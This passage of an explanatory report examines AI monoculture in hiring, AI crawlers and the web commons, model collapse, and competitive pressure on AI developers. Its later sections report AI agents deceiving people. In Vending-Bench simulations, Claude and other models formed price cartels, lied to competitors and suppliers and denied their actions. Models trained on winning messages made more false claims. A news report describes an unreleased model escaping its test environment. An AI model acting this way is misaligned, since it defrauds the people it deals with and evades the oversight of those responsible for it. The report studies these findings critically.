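3. The rival can raise its own chance from 32.5% to 35% by switching as well, so it does.
4. Both firms now use the same ranking. If the first firm misses her, the second misses her too.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
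|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Own staff | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Own staff | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet when both use it, both end up worse off than before. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when nothing malfunctions. It arises only if the algorithm is better than the staff, but not by too much. With these numbers, the algorithm has to find the outstanding candidate between 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, the second firm would keep using its own staff, and above it, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than relying on two independent teams.

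Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses second must be better off when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them worse off in total.

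The conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors and fail in others, including one in which sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In an example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan put the loss at about 4% of the total quality of the people hired. In another example, with three firms, each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit for the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve drastically when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of following it. For example, a small firm might approach the candidate in fifth place because its competitors are all pursuing the first.

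The theory therefore gives employers only modest reason to worry. It also measures welfare by the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out what happens to applicants whom every firm rejects.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Whether applicants face the one-in-five case or the one-in-ten-million case depends on how far the systems' errors overlap. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. In their experiments, errors reliably overlapped more when models shared training data. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) and depended on the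 method of adaptation.

Commercial systems from different companies also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three products for each of three tasks (recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text), using eleven datasets in all. On one set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On every dataset, all three products failed together more often than chance would predict.

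Toups and colleagues did not study hiring systems, but they did compare skin-disease models with dermatologists, and the dermatologists agreed with one another even more than the models did. Human judgement therefore isn't always the independent alternative that it is in the two-firm model.

The largest test of language models is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It has three parts:

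| Material | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance |
| Multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% of the time, against 13% by chance |
| CVs paired with job descriptions | 20 | 1,800 pairs | The models' ratings departed from human ratings in similar ways |

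Some of this agreement is harmless, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But an employer may not avoid monoculture by choosing a different supplier. In the two leaderboard tests, models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If every employer buys one of the most accurate models, their screening mistakes may become more alike.

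Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers deciding independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all employers used the same model, 75% would necessarily get none, since every employer would invite the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants were poor candidates, so these figures are not error rates.

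### Tests on hiring from 2026

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, whose software screens applicants through online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's current employees from other people in its database. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

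The software advised against 41.8% of applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because employers rarely look further at those applicants. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues account for that variation and also find more overlap than chance would produce.

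Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who plays badly one evening because they are tired carries that result into later applications. Also, 42 models served more than one company, so those companies' screening overlapped automatically.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. This supports the view that a common supplier creates extra overlap, but the comparison understates how much human employers' rejections would overlap with real applicants. The economists designed the fictional CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even independent employers will tend to reject the weaker ones. Bommasani and colleagues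 had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the 4% deserved a job.

The researchers could, however, test whether any of pymetrics's models would pass these people. They had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Applicants in the simulation still needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

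Language models show a similar pattern in simulated hiring. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models from different companies a job vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which one to call for an interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. Random choices would exclude about 1% of applicants. The raw models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%.

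Most of the increase came from the models getting better at the task. After post-training, their choices depended more on skills, degrees and past jobs, so they agreed more about who fitted the vacancy. But their biases also became more alike. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The profiles were short and the models fairly small, so real rates may differ. The mechanism is still worrying, because an older applicant rejected by one biased employer can normally try another, and that helps less when the employers' models share the same bias.

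### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that many employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he began to suspect an automated decision when one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night.

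The main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it. Mobley and the applicants who have joined him allege that Workday's tools screen out people by race, age and disability, partly through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies this. It told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its tools look only at qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

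In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. She let the rest proceed on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers. On 22 June 2026, she largely rejected another attempt by Workday to narrow the case. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), claims under the federal disability law and California's employment law can go ahead, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. The California claims cover people who live and applied elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday built and ran the screening tools from California. The June ruling did not decide the merits, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. By July 2026, no court had decided whether the software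 discriminated against anyone.

A hundred rejections are not enough to answer that question. If employers turn down 98 of every 100 applicants, about 13% of equally promising people who apply for a hundred jobs will be rejected every time by chance. The applicants need evidence about how the tools treat whole groups, which the lawsuit may force Workday to disclose.

As with RealPage, a common supplier gives people who were harmed a single company to sue. But discrimination law covers only some of these harms. A shared model that rejected someone at every employer that used it because of an unusual job title could damage that person's career as much as discrimination would, and the law Mobley relies on would offer no remedy unless the error also disadvantaged a protected group.

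### When a shared model is better

Employers have serious reasons to share a screening model. One good model may make fewer mistakes than ten mediocre recruiters, an auditor has to examine only one system, and a correction reaches every employer at once.

The argument from accuracy has some experimental support. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one vacancy. Employers did best when they used the latest models, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models. When all employers used the same model, the people they hired got jobs with employers they liked better, because favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. The number of jobs stayed the same, so the vacancies they turned down went to others. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications.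 Sending thirty applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

These benefits go to employers and, on average, to applicants. An applicant whom the model misjudges gains only if the improvement corrects that mistake. If the error rate of the shared model in the opening example fell from 20% to 5%, one qualified applicant in twenty would still be shut out.

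An audit of a supplier can miss racial disparities if it pools results from different employers. With all its clients' results combined, pymetrics passed the usual American test for such disparities, which requires each group's pass rate to be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let suppliers merge data from different employers, which would hide these differences. An audit of one supplier also can't show whether its competitors reject the same people.

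Corrections spread quickly through a shared model, but only after somebody notices the error. Wrongful rejections are hard to notice because employers see how the people they hire perform but learn nothing about those they turned away. Separate suppliers, meanwhile, have little reason to concentrate on people whom every system misjudges. Toups and colleagues found that when one commercial system improved, only 10% of the improvement was on cases that both competitors had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements.

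The case for sharing a model is therefore strongest when it is much more accurate than the alternatives, auditors check each job separately, and rejected applicants have another way to get an interview. Employers could, for example, interview a few rejected applicants at random. If each of the ten employers in the opening example interviewed one in ten of the applicants it rejected, the share of qualified applicants without any interview would fall from 20% to 7%, and employers would learn where the model had been wrong. This would be expensive. An average pymetrics position, with about 2,400 applications, would need roughly 100 extra interviews. Interviewing one in a hundred would take only ten, but would still leave 18% of qualified applicants without an interview.

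## AI crawlers and the shared web

Developers train language models largely on text from the open web. Many developers collect this text from the same websites at the same time, and the websites pay much of the cost.

A crawler is a program that requests a web page, saves a copy and follows its links to other pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes between crawlers that gather training data, those that supply AI search engines and those that fetch pages in response to a chatbot user's question. Demand for pages continues after training. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) counted about 11,100 visits a day in the site's own server logs from the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, compared with 790 from the one that collects OpenAI's training data. The figures are from a single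 marketing site, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere.

### Who pays for a crawler's visit

Every visit to a website uses servers and bandwidth that the site's owner pays for. Human visitors may help cover this cost by seeing adverts, subscribing or donating, but crawlers can't, although search engines' crawlers traditionally led readers to the site later.

In an invented example, a fresh copy of a website is worth £20 to a developer after its own costs, and each copy costs the site £100. If twenty developers each take a copy, they gain £400 in total and the site loses £2,000. A developer that holds back gives up £20 and reduces the site's loss by only a twentieth. Most of the cost here falls on the site, whereas the bidders in the Tullock contest wasted their own money. If all twenty developers shared one copy, they would still gain £400 and the site would lose only £100.

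Real crawlers duplicate work even within one company. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, point out that several teams at a large company may take the same data without knowing about each other.

In the Foundation's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of programs that collect images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. On these figures, a bot's page view caused, on average, more than three times as much of this traffic as a person's.

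Crawlers cost Wikimedia more to serve than human readers do because they request obscure pages as well as popular ones, and the obscure pages have to come from a core data centre. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia stores recently requested pages in regional data centres, so a nearby copy is usually available.

The extra load from AI crawlers leaves less room for sudden peaks in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

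The developers were not solely to blame. In a comment under the republished post, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that Wikimedia offers its text as a bulk download but had not offered one for its media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that bots also scrape content available in bulk, and that their operators probably prefer one tool that works on every site. A bulk download therefore saves money only if developers use it.

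The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its draft plan for 2026–27 but gave no new measurement. It wants to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers (Datta, 2026). Human page views over several months of 2025 were roughly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to a Foundation statement quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Foundation attributes the drop partly to AI answers, many of which draw on Wikipedia. It relies on small donations from readers, and fewer potential donors are visiting while its costs rise.

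Figures for the whole web vary with what they count. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports data from the company 51Degrees, which also show that visits by AI bots rose more than 60% in a year. Cloudflare's chief executive said in June 2026 that bots of all kinds had overtaken humans in web traffic. Cloudflare sees a large part of the internet's traffic, but it also sells tools for managing bots.

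### The escalation between sites and crawlers

Most sites rely on robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages crawlers should stay away from, but crawlers can ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, reports that site owners still turned to robots.txt quickly. In the year to April 2024, the share of text restricted from AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in a group of training datasets, and to over a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites.

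These restrictions also affect archives. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the 50 most common web domains in a dataset of captioned images. Sites hosting about 47% of the images completely barred OpenAI's training crawler by name. Sites hosting 27% did the same to the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of the web serves researchers as well as AI developers. No site completely barred Google's image crawler by name, presumably because sites want visitors from Google's search engine.

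*Web Crawler Restrictions* cites a study in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some used false names. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore the file and get around limits on how much they may request. Search Engine Journal warns that fetches on behalf of a chatbot user may also bypass it. A developer that respects the file can therefore miss material that its rivals collect by ignoring it.

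Some sites no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots that are not on an approved list. Other sites slow down suspicious visitors or show them decoy pages.

Bot operators have responded to blocking by disguising their crawlers. At the magazine publisher People Inc., which blocks tens of millions of AI crawler requests, the chief innovation officer described bots that return without a name, then pose as humans or as Google's crawler, and finally arrive through home internet connections. Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* also reports that one account tried to open about a million *Financial Times* articles in eight hours, using roughly 700,000 internet addresses. Reach, a British newspaper publisher, counted over 100 million successful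 scrapes in six months despite the industry's defences.

Small sites have fewer ways to respond. *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*, a newsletter article, describes how OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, a seller of 3D models, so often that its online shop went down. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports similar strain on volunteer software projects, for which lawsuits are impractical. Filters that block crawlers can also turn away human visitors, and a list of approved crawlers shuts out any archive or researcher that nobody thought to add.

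A small site that blocks AI crawlers may also become harder to find, but allowing them brings fewer readers than search engines once did. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source within the summary in 1% of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since they may appear mostly for questions that need only a short answer. Explica's *AI Bot Scraping Is Becoming a Bigger Problem for European Publishers* reports that European publishers get one human visitor from an AI application for every 179 visits by AI bots, according to the company TollBit.

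### How rare cases vanish from training data

The quality of the web's text is a second shared resource. Crawlers increasingly collect text that language models wrote, so each developer whose model adds text to the web may degrade that quality for all the others.

Model collapse is the gradual deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases. In the late stage, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

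The early stage needs nothing more than chance. Suppose that a collection holds 10,000 texts, one of which is about a rare disease. A model learns the exact share of every subject and writes 10,000 new texts, picking each subject at random in those proportions. The next model learns only from the new texts. On average, one of them is about the disease, but the chance that none is equals

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

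If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover the subject. Commoner subjects are safer, but the risk grows with each generation:

| Texts on the subject at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 in 10,000 | almost never | 0.2% | 3% |

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the texts in a chain like this eventually all cover a single subject, though with 10,000 texts that would take thousands of generations. Real models also introduce errors because they can be too simple for the data and their training is imperfect.

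To test this with a language model, the researchers further trained a small one from Meta on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Performance fell when later generations were trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly when each was also trained on a random 10% of them. In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

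The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of the loss. The models generated text with a method that favours likely wording, which removes rare cases by itself. They were also tiny by current standards.

### Whether keeping human text prevents collapse

Developers don't normally throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. Generating more synthetic text without keeping the originals slowed the increase in errors but didn't stop it.

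They also proved the difference for a simple statistical model. If data are replaced, each generation adds as much error as the first one had, so the tenth has ten times the original error. If data accumulate, the new material is a shrinking part of the total, and the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original. This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. The protection was weaker in a test with images of faces, where errors still grew slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

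Other researchers doubt that old data are enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and suggests that each generation of models may need fresh human data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions and argues that the popular debate has oversimplified the threat. Under one definition, a model avoids collapse if its error stops growing, even if that error is higher than it would have been had the model learned only from human text. Researchers agree more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable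 with synthetic data alone and that a high enough share of real data is critical.

Most of this research studies a single model that learns from its own output, but on the web, many developers' models learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves for several standard statistical methods that the outcome depends on which models learn from which. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the chain leads back to a stable source, such as human text. If two models learn only from each other, both collapse. A third model that learns from one of them also collapses, even if it uses human text as well. In this theory, one developer's carelessness can therefore damage other developers' models, even those trained with care.

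Large commercial models therefore look unlikely to collapse completely as long as developers keep their older human text. They are more likely to get worse at rare subjects and at recent events, which the older text doesn't cover. If sites block crawlers, new human text becomes harder to get, and developers who collected human text early have an advantage.

### Managing the web as a commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined how communities shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without ruining them, in some cases for centuries. Successful communities tended to meet eight conditions, and the web meets few of them.

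| Ostrom's condition | Situation on the web |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Licences and approved lists set limits, but disguised crawlers get past them |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match costs with benefits | Paid access can do this, while robots.txt can't |
| A say for the people whom the rules affect | Mostly private deals between companies |
| Monitoring of users | Sites can count visits but often can't tell who sent the crawler |
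| Penalties that start small and increase | Some sites limit heavy users before blocking them, but there is no common scale |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly lawsuits, which small sites can't afford |
| Official recognition of the community's own rules | The legal force of robots.txt is unsettled |
| Several levels of organisation for a large resource | Little connects individual sites' rules with national or international ones |

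Licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies have spread quickly. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 by April 2026, alongside 97 American copyright lawsuits. These licences make developers pay, but negotiating one is worthwhile mainly for large publishers.

Charging for access could help smaller sites. A charge of £100 per copy would deter each of the twenty developers in the earlier example from making their own copy, but they could share one for £5 each. Cloudflare planned to charge crawlers for every visit but has replaced this with "pay per use", according to AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare*. AI companies now offer to pay when they use a publisher's content, for instance to answer a question. This rewards valuable writing, but if a crawler copies a million pages and uses ten, the site could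 still bear most of the cost of serving them.

Technical standards cost little and are open to everyone. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, created a working group to standardise how sites state their preferences on AI use of their content. A standard would make those preferences clearer, but crawlers could still ignore them.

All these remedies depend on knowing who is visiting a site, so the most useful next step may be a law requiring crawlers to identify themselves. Digiday reports that over 300 publishing executives lobbied the US Congress for such a bill in September 2026, and that a coalition of publishers urged the British government to back a similar one in October. Such a law would make crawlers easier to limit and monitor, though operators abroad might ignore it.

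Private licensing would not give small sites or volunteers a say. Wikimedia sells high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) warn that Wikimedia could become dependent on its heaviest users. They propose a levy on large-scale AI use, a cap on any one company's share of Wikimedia's budget, and community oversight of the deals. These proposals come closer than private licences to Ostrom's conditions for managing a shared resource, because the people who maintain the resource would help set the terms.

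These payments do not keep generated text out of the training data. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers share the information needed to trace which text came from a model. Each developer would bear the cost of tracing its own output, but much of the benefit would go to its competitors.

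## Competition that rewards deception and weaker safeguards

A developer that pays to trace its model's output has less to spend on improving the model than a rival that doesn't. If customers choose by quality and price, the careful developer loses some of them. This is selection pressure, the tendency of competition to keep and copy whatever wins, whether or not anyone wanted it. It acts on products, because companies keep the messages and models that sell best, and on developers, because a company that skips precautions can get ahead of one that takes them.

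### How winning messages change a model

An invented example shows how a small advantage can spread. A shop's language model writes product descriptions, and 2% of them contain a made-up claim. Customers compare two descriptions at a time, and they prefer one with a made-up claim to an honest one 60% of the time. The shop then trains the next version of the model on the winners. If a share p of all descriptions contain made-up claims, the share among the winners is

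p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

The share rises only from 2% to 2.4% after one round, but it reaches 11% after ten rounds and 46% after twenty. This happens without anyone at the shop asking for lies, and the sales figures improve each round.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran roughly one such round with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

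For each item, a model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with a different biography, commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it on the message the majority preferred and the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

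The trained models then competed against their untrained versions before the simulated audience, while a larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, which on average produced slightly larger gains:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims | Messages with other harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
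| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

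The false claims were often small. A trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

### How far to trust the simulated audience

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. The 14% is a relative increase on a low rate and amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two gradings the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate.

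The clearest effect was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims nearly tripled, a result all three gradings confirmed. But Llama's posts became more accurate after training. After rejection fine-tuning on sales pitches, Qwen's misleading claims rose by more than half but its win rate barely changed, so selection for winning messages can't easily explain the rise. Training a model on its own output may introduce some errors regardless of which messages the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two causes.

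The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou repeated the experiment using age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but false claims in the election task did not.

In 925 comparisons, human readers preferred the trained Llama model's product description 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The pitches were therefore more attractive to people, but the deception might not survive in a market. The simulated customers saw only the two messages and never received the product, whereas a real customer who finds that a watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Such penalties would work better for watch cases than for campaign statements, which voters have fewer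 ways to check.

Model providers can block some of this training. OpenAI's tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to tune gpt-4o-mini, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media attention.

### Vending machines run by competing agents

Agents can also behave badly in a simulated market they were not trained for. The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to manage stock, set prices and deal with difficult suppliers. The agent's score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

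Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later in simulated time, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

Later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did not use the other tactics. But *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that the next model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion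 in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs.

Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than its predecessors. Shop owners who chose models by their final balance would therefore select for more deceptive ones. But honesty may not explain the lower score. On its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while working through a problem) as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which can make an agent lose track of its business. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on a different test, Blueprint-Bench 2.

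In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a vending simulation. The agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A single round isn't enough to establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol won because it broke the deal.

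### A model of the safety race

Competition can push a company to take fewer precautions than it would prefer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It assumes that finishing first matters enormously and that precautions slow a team down.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ |
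| μ | How much capability matters compared with skipping precautions |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

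Consider the case where two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI, and there is no risk of disaster. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it finishes first 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases. Its chance of success rises to 53.6% while the other team's falls to 40.5%, which gives the other team a reason to cut its own precautions.

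The cutting stops where another small cut, ε, no longer pays. Such a cut raises a team's chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Finishing first instead of watching a rival do so is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. However, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en),

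or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. In the worked case, both teams end up at s = 0.5. Each then has only a 25% chance of success, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Both would have done better if neither had started cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

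| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one.

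A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team lowers its safety just enough that its closest rival gains nothing by trying to overtake it. The leading team's safety level is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while a team that leads by 1 chooses complete safety.

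The model leaves out customers, courts, employees and regulators, any of whom may punish a careless developer. It also treats the race as a single event, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can react to their rivals.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers slowed parts of their work and called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI slowed first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training, the training of its most advanced models, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. By 11 September, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

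Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that recent incidents with AI agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

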